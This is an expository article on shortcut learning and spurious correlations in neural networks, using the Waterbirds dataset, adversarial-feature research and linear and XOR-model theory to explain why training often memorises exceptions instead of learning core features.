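# Learned Representations and Memorised Correlations: What Separates Robust from Biased Neural Networks under Distribution Shift

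## Three ways a network can fit its training data

A neural network is a computer program whose output depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. To build an image classifier, engineers collect pictures, label each one, and run a training procedure that adjusts the weights until the outputs match the labels. They also want the network to label pictures outside the collection correctly. Matching the training labels does not guarantee this, because a network can do so in three ways. It can compute the property that defines the task, compute another property that usually accompanies it, or store individual pictures with their labels. Researchers study these differences under the headings of shortcut learning, spurious correlation, memorisation and out-of-distribution generalisation. The differences matter most when the data change after training. *Shortcut Learning in Deep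 Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a network that classifies cows correctly on grassland but fails when they stand elsewhere, because it was using the grass to identify them.

The standard training procedure is empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. Take $n$ training examples, each an input $x_i$ with a label $y_i$, and a loss $\ell$ that grows as the prediction gets worse. ERM looks for the weights $\theta$ with the lowest average loss:

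$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i))$$

The formula does not account for how a network computes its predictions, so two networks with the same average loss are equally good by this standard.

A deep network works in layers, and it helps to cut it in two just before the end. The hidden layers turn the input into a list of numbers, the representation. The last layer, or readout, takes a weighted sum of those numbers and turns it into a label. With two classes coded as $-1$ and $+1$, the prediction is

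$$C(x) = \text{sgn}\Big(b + \sum_j w_j f_j(x)\Big)$$

where the $f_j(x)$ are the numbers in the representation, the $w_j$ are the last layer's weights and $b$ is a constant. A property of the picture can affect the answer only if the representation encodes it and the last layer gives it weight. So a network may encode a bird's shape quite well and still answer from something else.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a network trains on and the data people later use it on. A core feature is a property of the input whose relation to the label holds in training and under the shifts one has in mind. A spurious feature, or shortcut, is a property that predicts the label in training but not under the shift. If a network's predictions follow the core feature, the network is robust. If they follow the spurious feature, it is biased. ("Biased" in this sense has nothing to do with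 the constant $b$, which unfortunately goes by the name of bias too.)

### What "memorised correlation" runs together

People who say that a network has "only memorised correlations" could mean two quite different things.

Memorisation could mean that a network stored individual training examples. In example-level memorisation, the network gets a training example right only because that example was in the training set. If it were retrained without the example, it would get that example wrong. What the network stored about that picture does not help it with new ones.

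People who say a network has memorised a correlation may instead mean that it uses a shortcut, which is a general rule that works on new pictures as long as they come from the same source as the training pictures. To classify a bird from the background, a network has to turn raw pixels into something like "water" or "land", and do it for oceans, lakes and different kinds of forest. This is a learned representation in the ordinary sense, though it represents the background rather than the bird.

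A network that computes the core feature also exploits a correlation, the one between the property and the label. This correlation differs from a shortcut in how it behaves when the data change.

Geirhos and colleagues sort decision rules by the tests they pass. Overfitting rules fit the training data but fail on an independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) test set, which contains new examples from the same distribution as the training set. Simply storing the training examples is one such rule. Shortcut rules pass the i.i.d. test but fail on data that differ systematically from the training set. The intended solution fits the training data and passes both tests.

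Geirhos and colleagues use a toy task, telling stars from moons, to show that different rules can fit the same training data. In the training images, the stars are at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are at the top left or bottom right. A network could solve the task in at least three ways, by using shape, the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or location. A three-layer fully connected network learned to use location. It did very well on new images with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes could appear anywhere. Geirhos and colleagues point out that the network could not have inferred from the training data which rule its makers intended. They add in a footnote that a convolutional network, which applies the same filters at every position, could not have taken this shortcut.

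Storage and shortcuts are easy to confuse, and one example in the same paper does so. It illustrates shortcut learning among humans with Bob, a student who learns a history book by rote and does well in a multiple-choice exam. But Bob stored the items, whereas the network in the star-and-moon task did not store its training images and would have classified new images from the same distribution correctly.

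### Waterbirds, worked through

Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset that turns these distinctions into arithmetic. They cut birds out of one collection of photographs and pasted them onto landscapes from another. Seabirds and waterfowl (gulls, pelicans, mallards and so on) carry the label "waterbird", and all other species carry the label "landbird". The water backgrounds show oceans and natural lakes, the land backgrounds bamboo or broadleaf forest. In the training set, 95% of the birds of each class appear on the matching background. *ExMap* (2024), a paper on finding such groups automatically, lists the counts:

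| Training images | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

The four groups add up to the 4,795 training images that Sagawa and colleagues report. Landbirds on land and waterbirds on water are the majority groups, where background and label agree. The 184 landbirds on water and the 56 waterbirds on land are the minority groups. The test set instead splits each class evenly between the two backgrounds, with 2,255 landbirds and 642 waterbirds on each.

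The table below compares three idealised classifiers. The background rule labels an image "waterbird" whenever it detects water. The background rule with exceptions does the same, except on the 240 minority images in the training set, which it has stored with their correct labels. The shape rule classifies the bird by its shape. Since no real network identifies birds perfectly, the table also includes a shape rule that misclassifies one bird in twenty, regardless of background.

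| Rule | All training images | Minority images in training | New images, training mix | New images, balanced | New minority images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 95% | 0% | 95% | 50% | 0% |
| Background with exceptions | 100% | 100% | 95% | 50% | 0% |
| Shape, perfect | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Shape, one error in twenty | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |

The plain background rule misclassifies 240 training images, so training accuracy distinguishes it from the shape rule. The shape rule and the background rule with exceptions both classify every training image correctly, so training accuracy does not distinguish them, and a low training loss is equally consistent with either.

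The stored exceptions don't help on new images with the same mix as the training set, because none of these images is among the 240 stored. Both background rules therefore score 95%. The perfect shape rule scores 100%, but the imperfect shape rule also scores 95%, so this test alone can't distinguish it from the background rules.

On the balanced test set, both background rules score 50%, while each shape rule scores 95% or more. A classifier that always answered "landbird" would score 78% on that set, higher than either background rule. Because the two background rules score the same, telling them apart requires comparing training images with new images from the minority groups. The plain background rule fails on both, while the rule with stored exceptions scores 100% on the training images and 0% on the new ones.

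Real networks fall between these cases. Sagawa and colleagues used ERM to train a ResNet-50, a standard image network pretrained on other pictures, for 300 passes through the Waterbirds training set. It reached 100% accuracy on every training group. Its average test accuracy was 97.3%, with each group weighted by its share of the training set to approximate accuracy on the training mix. Its worst-group accuracy, the test accuracy on the group it handled worst, was 60.0%.

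Neither background rule could have produced the 60%, so the network must have used the bird to some extent, but much less than its training accuracy suggests. In the worst group, accuracy fell from 100% on training images to 60% on new ones of the same kind, which suggests that the network classified roughly four in ten of that group's training images correctly only because it had trained on them. This is almost invisible in the average accuracy, because the minority groups make up only 5% of the weight, and even a 40% error rate on both lowers the average by only two points.

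After only one pass through the data, the same kind of network had a worst-group accuracy of 7.1% in training and 6.7% at test, with a test average of 93.8%. The similar training and test accuracies gave no sign of memorisation, and the network came close to classifying birds by background alone. Always answering "landbird" would also fail on waterbirds in a forest, but the test average would then have been 77%.

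The 60% figure means little without the training details. For ordinary training on Waterbirds, *ExMap* reports a worst-group accuracy of 76.8% in one table and 41.1% in another. *ExMap* also tested reliance on backgrounds directly by removing them from the test images, and the ordinarily trained network's accuracy fell from 98.1% to 44.2%. Some of that drop may come from how unusual a bird looks without a background.

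The odd look of the images is a wider problem with Waterbirds, which researchers still use as a benchmark, for instance in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026). *SpurLens* (2025) used the dataset to test language models that accept images but had not been trained on Waterbirds, and found significant performance gaps between favourable and unfavourable backgrounds in every model it examined. It also warns that such models may err because the pasted birds look unlike anything in their training data, rather than because of a correlation between birds and backgrounds. The arithmetic above holds for networks trained on Waterbirds, but the dataset is weaker evidence about other models.

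### When a relation counts as stable

In statistics, "spurious" usually means non-causal. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) illustrates this with tides and light at night, which vary together because the phase of the moon affects both. Changing the tide would not brighten the night. Under a definition based on distribution shift, a feature is spurious only if its correlation with the target fails in the new setting. The tide is therefore a good predictor of moonlight for someone who stays on the same coast, but becomes a spurious feature for someone who moves to a harbour where lock gates hold back the tide.

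The formal version uses the notion of an environment, which is any setting that supplies data with its own distribution $P_e(x, y)$. A feature $\phi(x)$ has a stable, or invariant, relation to the label if

$$P_e(y \mid \phi(x)) = P_{e'}(y \mid \phi(x)) \quad \text{for all environments } e, e' \text{ under consideration.}$$

In words: once you know the feature, the chances of each label are the same wherever the example comes from.

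In the Waterbirds training set, a picture with a water background shows a waterbird with probability $1057/(1057+184)$, or 85%. In the balanced test set the probability is $642/(642+2255)$, or 22%, which is the share of waterbirds in that set, so the background no longer helps predict the label. The species determines the label in both sets because Sagawa and colleagues assigned the labels by species.

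A core feature has to be predictive as well as stable. Stability alone is a weak requirement, because a feature unrelated to the label in any distribution is also stable, provided the class proportions stay the same.

*Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) uses a second convention, which conditions on the label rather than the feature. It splits the input into a part $x^c$ for which $P(x^c \mid y)$ is the same in training and test, and a part $x^s$ for which $P(x^s \mid y)$ differs. By Bayes' rule, the two conventions agree if the label frequencies stay the same or the feature fully determines the label. They can disagree when a core feature is only partly informative and one class becomes more common. In Waterbirds, the share of water backgrounds among waterbirds falls from 95% in training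 to 50% in test, and the background is spurious under both conventions.

A definition that compares environments also implies a requirement for the training data. *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them* (Sreekumar and Boddeti, 2023) states that a model can distinguish spurious from invariant features only if the training set contains samples where the spurious correlation fails. The star-and-moon set has no such samples, but Waterbirds has 240, which provide evidence against the background rule. A network can fit these samples by relying more on the bird, or it can memorise them and keep the background rule. The next section covers theory on why ordinary training so often leads to memorisation.

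### What ordinary test data cannot settle

The standard check on a trained network is its accuracy on held-out data, which are examples set aside at random from the same collection. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) explains why this check can fail to distinguish between predictors. A training pipeline is underspecified, in the paper's terms, if it could return many predictors that have about the same held-out performance but may behave very differently on other kinds of data. A pipeline that selects predictors only by held-out performance returns an arbitrary one of these, even when one of them has exactly the structure the pipeline's makers wanted.

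D'Amour and colleagues separate this from an older explanation, which they call structural failure. In such a failure, the robust predictor does worse on the training distribution because the spurious feature carries information that the core feature lacks. In their example, a network for diagnosing skin lesions relied on ink marks that doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors' judgement may have used information that the photograph does not show, so a predictor would have to use the ink to get the best held-out score. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, prove a result of this kind for regression. They show a trade-off between spurious correlation and test loss, which implies that spurious correlations can improve performance on the training distribution.

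Networks trained with the same recipe should all show the same defect if the conflict is structural, but should differ from one another if the pipeline is underspecified. D'Amour and colleagues repeated training in several applications, from medical imaging to language processing, changing as little as the random seed that sets the initial weights. Held-out performance stayed the same but behaviour on harder tests varied, so underspecification was at least part of the problem in every application.

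Waterbirds is a borderline case. In principle there is no conflict, since the species fixes the label and a perfect shape rule beats the background rule on any mix. But a network identifies some birds poorly, and for those the background is informative on the training mix, because a doubtful bird over water is probably a waterbird. A network that uses both shape and background then gets the best held-out score. A structural conflict can therefore still arise whenever the core feature is hard to compute.

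D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests, which evaluate a predictor on inputs chosen to probe one particular aspect of it. They describe three types, each with a counterpart on Waterbirds. A stratified test splits ordinary test data by some attribute and compares accuracy across the parts, as in measuring worst-group accuracy. A shifted test changes the distribution, as the balanced test set does. A contrastive test modifies single examples, for instance by pasting the same bird onto a lake and then into a forest, and checks whether the prediction changes. This is the most direct of the three because everything except the background stays fixed. However, it requires editing the background alone, which is easy with pasted birds but not with a chest X-ray.

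### Is it all correlation anyway?

A serious objection to all of this is that a network trained by ERM only learns correlations between inputs and labels. On this view, bird shape and background both correlate with the label, and calling one of them "core" only expresses the observer's preference.

The shape rule and the background rule both rely on correlations in the broad sense adopted by *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, which counts any observed relationship between two variables as a correlation. But the two correlations behave differently when the background changes, and anyone can measure this difference with a balanced test set.

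A harder version of the objection comes from work on adversarial examples. These are inputs with a tiny, deliberate change, invisible to people, that makes a network give a wrong answer. Many researchers took them for bugs, a sign that networks fit noise. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that networks respond here to real regularities that people cannot perceive. They define a feature as any function $f$ from inputs to numbers, scaled to mean zero and unit variance. The feature is useful if it correlates with the label, so that $\mathbb{E}[y \cdot f(x)] \geq \rho$ for some $\rho > 0$. It is robustly useful if a correlation survives even when an adversary picks the worst small change $\delta$ for each input:

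$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \geq \gamma, \quad \gamma > 0$$

A useful feature that fails this condition for every such $\gamma$ is a useful non-robust feature.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" shows that networks can learn from predictive patterns that people cannot see. The experiment slightly altered each training image in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, until an ordinary network assigned it to another class, then relabelled the image with that class. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled, with dogs under the label "cat". A fresh network was trained on this set and tested on unaltered photographs. When the new classes were chosen at random, its accuracy was 63.3%, compared with 95.3% for a network trained on the original data and 10% for guessing. In a stricter version, all images from the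 same original class received the same wrong label, so a network that relied on the visible content would have scored close to zero. The network scored 43.7%, so it must have learned something from the invisible changes that also helps classify real photographs.

Later papers dispute parts of this interpretation. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features respond to small, highly predictive pieces of ordinary visible features, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, which would make them much less alien. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that if non-robust features were as useful as natural ones, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone, and concludes that they fail this test. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) holds that some adversarial examples exploit no such feature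 and are just blind spots of one particular set of weights, a possibility Ilyas and colleagues had already allowed for. Still, the 43.7% is difficult to explain without some regularity that is invisible to people and holds on new images, and the objection depends only on such a regularity existing.

In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, Buckner (2020) argues that classifying features as either signal or noise is too narrow, and adds a third category, the artifact. His simplest example is a lens flare in a photograph. It contains reliable information about where the light source is, so it isn't noise, but it isn't part of the scene either. Whether it counts as an artifact depends on the purpose of the image, since a surveyor would want the flare gone but a film director may have put it there deliberately.

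Buckner connects this to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who called a thing "grue" if it is green before some future date and blue after it. Every emerald found so far fits "all emeralds are grue" exactly as well as "all emeralds are green", so these observations are no reason to prefer green. The background rule on Waterbirds poses a somewhat similar problem. It agrees with the shape rule on every majority image, so a dataset of only those images would contain no evidence against it.

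The reply to the objection must concede that no feature is core or spurious in itself. Geirhos and colleagues describe the intended solution as "in the eye of the beholder". A feature's status depends as much on the shift as on the task. If the same Waterbirds images were labelled by landscape instead of species, the background would be the core feature and the bird the shortcut. Red is an excellent feature for recognising stop signs unless the signs are painted green, which Sreekumar and Boddeti mention as an unnatural shift, in contrast to natural ones such as chipped edges.

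Whether non-robust features are spurious also depends on the shift. They are not spurious on ordinary photographs, where they remain predictive, but they become spurious when an adversary alters the images. Robustness as Ilyas and colleagues define it also differs from robustness to a change of background, so a claim that a network is "robust" is incomplete without the task and the shift. The water background in the Waterbirds training set is spurious, yet it is plausibly a robust feature by their definition, because no imperceptible change turns an ocean into a forest. Fine detail in the plumage could easily be non-robust by their definition and still be predictive on any background.

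Researchers must use judgement to decide which shifts to test, but once they have chosen, they can measure how a network performs. They can check whether its accuracy on waterbirds in a forest is 60% or 95%, and whether its answer changes when the lake behind the bird is replaced. A network that passes tests on backgrounds may still rely on a shortcut involving some other feature that nobody thought to vary.

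## Theory of why training favours shortcuts

Ordinary training often leads a network to memorise the Waterbirds images that contradict the background rule instead of relying more on the bird. Theorists have worked out why in models small enough to solve, most of them linear. Training a small nonlinear network also favours the shortcut, but for a different reason.

### A linear model with room for storage

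The clearest of the linear models comes from Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. Each example has a label $y = \pm 1$ and a spurious attribute $a = \pm 1$. If the task is to tell cows from camels, $y$ is the animal and $a$ is grass or sand. The input consists of $d + 2$ numbers:

$$x = (x_y,\ \gamma x_a,\ \epsilon)$$

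The core feature $x_y$ varies around $y$, and the spurious feature $x_a$ varies around $a$. The remaining $d$ numbers, $\epsilon$, are Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma_\epsilon^2$, unrelated to either feature. They represent details specific to a single picture, such as the exact arrangement of the grass.

In training, $a$ agrees with $y$ with probability $\rho = 0.9$. At test time the probability is 0.5, so the background no longer helps predict $y$. The scale $\gamma = 5$ makes the spurious feature five times as large as the core feature. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the input it multiplies, so a weight on a larger input changes faster. That weight can also be smaller and still have the same effect on the output.

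Bayat and colleagues trained a linear classifier on two versions of this data. In the version without noise, the classifier learned the spurious feature first and soon got the majority examples right. The minority examples, which it still misclassified, then pulled the weights towards the core feature, and the classifier ended up correct on new examples from both groups. In the version with noise, training began in the same way, but the classifier then fitted the minority examples through their noise. The training loss went to zero, but the classifier misclassified new minority examples. A variant with two spurious features gave a similar result, with accuracy no better than guessing on the smallest group.

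Their Theorem 2.2 turns the two runs into a general statement about ERM with a small penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$ on the size of the weights. It assumes that the number of training examples $n$ goes to infinity, that $\lambda$ goes to zero slowly enough for $\lambda\sqrt{n}$ to go to infinity, and that $\rho$ exceeds 0.501 in training. Three conclusions follow, each with probability tending to one:

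- The classifier labels every training example correctly.
- If $\sigma_\epsilon \to 0$, it answers $y$ on new examples.
- If $\sigma_\epsilon$ stays away from zero, $d \gg \log n$ and $\gamma \gg \sigma_\epsilon\sqrt{d/m}$, where $m = \rho n$ is the number of majority examples, it answers $a$ on new examples.

The condition on $d$ makes the noise vectors of different examples almost orthogonal, and the condition on $\gamma$ makes gradient descent learn the spurious feature fastest.

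The noise-free case takes only a little algebra. The proof sets $x_y = y$ and $x_a = a$ exactly. Call the score times the label the margin, so that a positive margin means a correct answer. With weights $w_y$, $w_a$ and $w_\epsilon$, the margins are

$$\text{majority: } w_y + \gamma w_a + y\, w_\epsilon \cdot \epsilon \qquad\qquad \text{minority: } w_y - \gamma w_a + y\, w_\epsilon \cdot \epsilon$$

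Without noise, the last terms vanish, and both margins are positive only if $w_y > \gamma |w_a|$. Any linear classifier that fits both groups must therefore rely on the core feature, and it predicts $y$ whatever the background.

Noise lets the classifier fit the minority examples without making $w_y$ larger than $\gamma w_a$. Adding a multiple of one minority example's noise vector to $w_\epsilon$ raises that example's margin and barely changes the others, because their noise vectors are almost orthogonal to it. Training can repeat this for each minority example. An example's contribution to the gradient is proportional to its remaining error, so once the minority examples are fitted, almost no gradient remains to raise $w_y$. A new minority example has a different noise vector, which the classifier has not memorised, so the classifier predicts from the background.

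Something similar happens in pictures, where the peculiar part might be a patch of background. Bombari and Mondelli (2024), in *How Spurious Features Are Memorized*, use "spurious" for a part of the input that has no relation to the label at all. They surrounded small images with random noise, trained models on them, and then showed the models the noise with the image blanked out. A model that still gives the right label can only have stored which noise went with which label. For two kinds of regression model related to neural networks, they prove that the covariance between such answers and the true labels is at most

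$$c\,\sqrt{R}\,\sqrt{\text{Var}(g)}$$

where $R$ is the model's error on new data, $g$ is the label, and $c$ measures how similar the model's features are for the full picture and for the noise alone. Storage of this kind therefore weakens as ordinary generalisation improves. The bound concerns average error, though, and a model can have a low average error while it stores a small minority.

### The price of an exception

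In the noisy version of the data, the core feature alone would also have fitted every training example. Both solutions have zero training error, so training error can't explain why the classifier learned a different one.

The usual explanation starts from the logistic loss, which never quite reaches zero. Once a classifier gets every example right, larger weights always lower the loss further. Soudry and colleagues (2018) showed that, for linear models, the direction of the weights converges to that of the max-margin solution, which has the smallest $\lVert w \rVert^2$ among all solutions that give every training example a margin of at least 1. Nearly all the linear results below rest on this finding, which allows solutions to be compared by the $\lVert w \rVert^2$ they need to reach that margin.

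Take Bayat and colleagues' data, and suppose for simplicity that the noise vectors are exactly orthogonal, each with squared length $D = \sigma_\epsilon^2 d$. The core rule needs $w_y = 1$ and nothing else, so its price is 1. The background rule needs only $w_a = 1/\gamma$ to give the majority a margin of 1, but this leaves the $k$ minority examples at a margin of $-1$. Each of them needs a lift of 2 from its noise, which costs $4/D$. The two prices are

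$$\text{core: } 1 \qquad\qquad \text{shortcut with storage: } \frac{1}{\gamma^2} + \frac{4k}{D}$$

With $\gamma = 5$, a thousand training examples of which 100 are in the minority, and $D = 1000$, the shortcut with storage needs a squared weight norm of $0.04 + 0.40 = 0.44$, less than half that of the core rule. The minimum-norm solution mixes the two, and relies more on the shortcut roughly whenever the sum is below 1. With $\gamma = 1$, the shortcut needs a squared norm of 1 before anything is stored, so its norm can never be smaller than the core rule's. In this model, training therefore favours the shortcut only when the shortcut is large compared with the core feature and the minority is small compared with the room for storage.

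This reasoning goes back to Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*. A model is overparameterised if it has more capacity than it needs to fit every training example. Sagawa and colleagues trained models of many sizes with a loss that gave each group equal total weight, and found that larger models did better on average but worse on the worst group. In CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, the task was to recognise blond hair and the spurious attribute was gender. Worst-group test error was 25.6% for the smallest network and above 60% for networks large enough to fit the training set perfectly. On Waterbirds, it was 26.6% for the best small model and 42.4% for the best large one.

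In Sagawa and colleagues' theoretical model, the core feature is at a disadvantage because it is noisy, rather than small as in the model above. A classifier that relies on a noisy core feature gets some examples wrong in every group, so it has to memorise a constant fraction of all $n$ training examples. A classifier that relies on a clean spurious feature has to memorise only the minority examples. Under fairly extreme conditions, with fewer than one example in 2,000 in the minority, they prove that a sufficiently overparameterised classifier gets at least two thirds of the worst group wrong. In a matching case where the classifier is too small to memorise the examples, the worst-group error stays below a quarter.

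Shortcuts arise easily when the core feature is noisy, but in many tasks the object's shape determines the label. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, therefore considered only tasks where ERM ought to succeed. In these tasks, the core feature predicts the label perfectly and has the same distribution everywhere, the spurious feature takes only two values, and the two features are independent given the label. In the simplest case, where each feature is a single number, the data consist of four distinct points and the max-margin classifier ignores the spurious feature. Yet classifiers trained on slightly richer tasks of this type do use it. Nagarajan and colleagues trace this to two kinds of skew in the data and show that, in their class of easy tasks, linear classifiers don't rely on the spurious feature when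 both skews are absent.

Geometric skew arises because a classifier needs larger weights to fit many examples with the core feature than to fit a few. It can therefore keep its weights smaller overall by using the background to fit the large majority and smaller core-feature weights to fit the minority.

Statistical skew concerns time, and it appears even on the four points. Let $u$ be the core feature's contribution to the margin and $v$ the spurious feature's, and let a share $p$ of the examples be in the majority. Under logistic loss $v$ stops growing when the pull from the majority balances the pull from the minority. Late in training this happens at

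$$v = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

which is 1.1 for $p = 0.9$. Meanwhile $u$ grows without limit, but only like the logarithm of training time. If time is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, it takes about 100,000 units before $v$ is a tenth of $u$, and about 6 billion before it is a twentieth. The max-margin solution is free of the shortcut, but nobody trains for long enough to reach it. On these four points the leftover $v$ does no damage, since $u$ is larger. It starts to matter when test backgrounds are more pronounced than any in training.

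Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, showed that a linear classifier can rely on a shortcut even when another feature predicts the label perfectly. In their data, one input coordinate is the label itself, another is the shortcut multiplied by $B = 10$, and the other 298 are noise. The shortcut agrees with the label in 90% of the training data and 10% of the test data. After 50,000 passes over 1,000 training examples, the classifier had a training accuracy of 100% and a loss of about $10^{-9}$, so training had not stalled, but its test accuracy was below 40%. It scored about 90% on new examples where the shortcut agreed with the label and about 30% on those where it did not.

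Their Theorem 1 gives conditions under which the max-margin classifier leans more on the shortcut than on the core feature, with probability at least $1 - 1/(3n)$. The training set has to be large enough. The number $k$ of leftover examples must be below $n/10$, and for certain constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ the theorem requires

$$d \geq C_1\, k \log(3n), \qquad B > C_2\sqrt{d/k}$$

The proof builds the noise weights by summing the noise vectors of the leftover examples, each multiplied by its example's label. This raises the leftover examples' margins by an amount that grows with $d$, but changes the other margins by an amount that grows only with $\sqrt{d}$. With enough noise dimensions, the model can therefore classify the leftover examples correctly with little effect on the others.

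Sagawa and colleagues attributed reliance on shortcuts to overparameterisation, but Puli and colleagues' classifier relied on one with only 300 weights for 1,000 examples. A corollary of Puli and colleagues' theorem covers such cases, in which the model has enough capacity to memorise the examples where the shortcut fails, but not the whole training set.

They attribute the problem to the max-margin solution itself, which requires every margin to be at least 1 but allows margins to be very unequal. A classifier that uses only the perfect core feature gives all examples the same margin. Conversely, they prove that with fewer weights than examples, a linear classifier with exactly equal margins on this data can use only the core feature. This motivates losses that push margins towards equality, which are one kind of change to the objective.

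Puli and colleagues' theorem also reveals a weakness in Theorem 2.2. Bayat and colleagues cite it to finish the proof of the shortcut case, but they require only that $d$ be much larger than $\log n$, whereas Puli and colleagues need $d$ to exceed the number of minority examples times a logarithm. With a million training examples, 100,000 of them in the minority, and 500 noise dimensions, $\log n$ is about 14, so $d$ is much larger. But a linear rule can fit arbitrary labels on at most about $2d$ random noise vectors, here 1,000. It therefore cannot memorise the 100,000 exceptions and can fit the training set only by following the core feature, so Theorem 2.2's first and third conclusions can't both hold. The shortcut case seems to require $d$ to grow with the size of the minority. This does not affect the simulations, and a network with millions of weights has more than enough capacity to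 memorise the 240 exceptions in Waterbirds.

### When the core feature is harder to compute

In all these models, a weighted sum of the inputs can extract the core feature as easily as the shortcut. Real core features are rarely this easy to extract. Recognising a gull takes several layers of processing, whereas the colour of the sea can be read almost directly from the pixels.

Simplicity bias is the tendency of gradient descent to learn simple functions of the input before, or instead of, complicated ones. Suppose each input has two coordinates that both determine the label, but a single threshold separates the classes on the first, while the second needs several because the classes alternate in bands. Shah and colleagues, in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), found that networks can rely on the simple coordinate alone, even though both predict perfectly. As Nagarajan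 and colleagues point out, this kind of explanation usually assumes that the shortcut never fails in training. It then applies to data like the stars and moons, where no training example contradicts the location rule. Its implications are less clear for Waterbirds, where 240 examples contradict the shortcut. "Simple" also depends on the network, since one architecture may easily learn a rule that another cannot.

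Gradient starvation, a term from Pezeshki and colleagues' *Gradient Starvation* (2021), explains why a network may never learn the slower feature as well as the faster one. Each example influences the weight updates in proportion to its remaining error. Under the logistic loss, this error is 0.5 at the start of training, when the margin is 0, and 0.007 at a margin of 5, about 75 times smaller. If the shortcut has already brought the majority examples to that margin, they contribute almost nothing towards learning the core feature, although they contain it and outnumber the rest.

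The shortcut misclassifies the minority examples, so their gradients stay large. Whether a network eventually learns the core feature then depends on how much these gradients alone can change its weights.

### The XOR model

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, preprint, June 2026) follows the competition between a shortcut and a core feature through an entire training run of a two-layer network. A weighted sum of the inputs can detect the shortcut but not the core feature.

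Each input is a list of $d$ numbers, all $+1$ or $-1$. The label is $y = -x_1 x_2$, which is $+1$ when the first two numbers differ and $-1$ when they match. This is the XOR, or "exclusive or", function. Either number alone tells nothing about the label. The third number $x_3$ is the shortcut, and it equals the label except in a share $q$ of cases, the minority group. The other $d - 3$ numbers are coin flips. The network has $p$ hidden units, or neurons:

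$$f(x) = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{j=1}^{p} c_j \max(0,\ w_j \cdot x)$$

A neuron is active when $w_j \cdot x$ is positive and outputs zero otherwise. Training adjusts both the input weights $w_j$ and the output weights $c_j$, starting from random values of size $\theta$. Four neurons are enough to compute the XOR exactly, so the network has the capacity to ignore the shortcut.

Training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each update from a batch of examples instead of the whole dataset. In this model, no example appears in more than one batch.

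LaBonte and Muthukumar divide each neuron's input weights into four parts: one in the direction that helps with the XOR (the signal), one in the opposing direction, one along $x_3$, and one along the coin flips. They track the size of each part through three phases, with learning rate $\eta$.

**Phase Ia** lasts only about $\sqrt{\log d}/(\eta\sqrt{d})$ steps. A neuron with a positive output weight helps classify the majority if its weight on $x_3$ is also positive, and hurts if that weight is negative. Training shrinks the weights that have the wrong sign until they pass through zero. At the end of the phase, every neuron's output weight and its weight on $x_3$ have the same sign.

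**Phase Ib** lasts about $\log\log d/\eta$ steps. With the signs aligned, the weight on $x_3$ grows exponentially. The signal part can also grow exponentially, at a rate of the same order, but it starts much smaller. Because $x_3$ correlates directly with the label, each step adds a term of order $\eta\theta$ to its weight, even when that weight is near zero. The corresponding term for the signal is smaller by a factor of about $\sqrt{d}$. By the end of the phase, the network's output on a typical input is $x_3$.

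**Phase II** takes up most of the run. The margins now sit close to two values, about $+M$ for majority examples and $-M$ for minority examples, and the weight $w_3$ on $x_3$ changes at each step by roughly

$$\eta\, w_3\,\big(1 - q - \psi(M)\big), \qquad \psi(M) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-M}}$$

Growth slows as $M$ increases because the majority examples have little error left. Meanwhile, the signal almost stops growing, partly because of gradient starvation and partly because of the neuron's shape. The neuron can learn the XOR only from inputs where the signal determines whether the neuron is active, and once the weight on $x_3$ is much larger than the others, $x_3$ determines this for nearly every input.

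Theorem 3.2 describes where this ends. For a wide enough network, a small enough learning rate and starting weights, large enough batches and $q \ll 1/\log d$, there is a constant $C$ such that, with probability at least $1 - d^{-C}$, the trained network has

$$\text{majority accuracy} \geq 1 - d^{-C}, \qquad \text{minority accuracy} \leq d^{-C}$$

As $d$ grows, the network gets every majority example right and every minority example wrong. The length of training makes this result stronger. Glasgow (2024) proved that a network of this type learns the XOR from only slightly more than $d$ examples when the data contain no shortcut. In one regime of the theorem, the network sees about that many examples, up to a very slowly growing factor. In the other, where the starting weights are much smaller, it takes as many steps as Glasgow's network and may see far more data, but it still follows the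 shortcut instead of the XOR.

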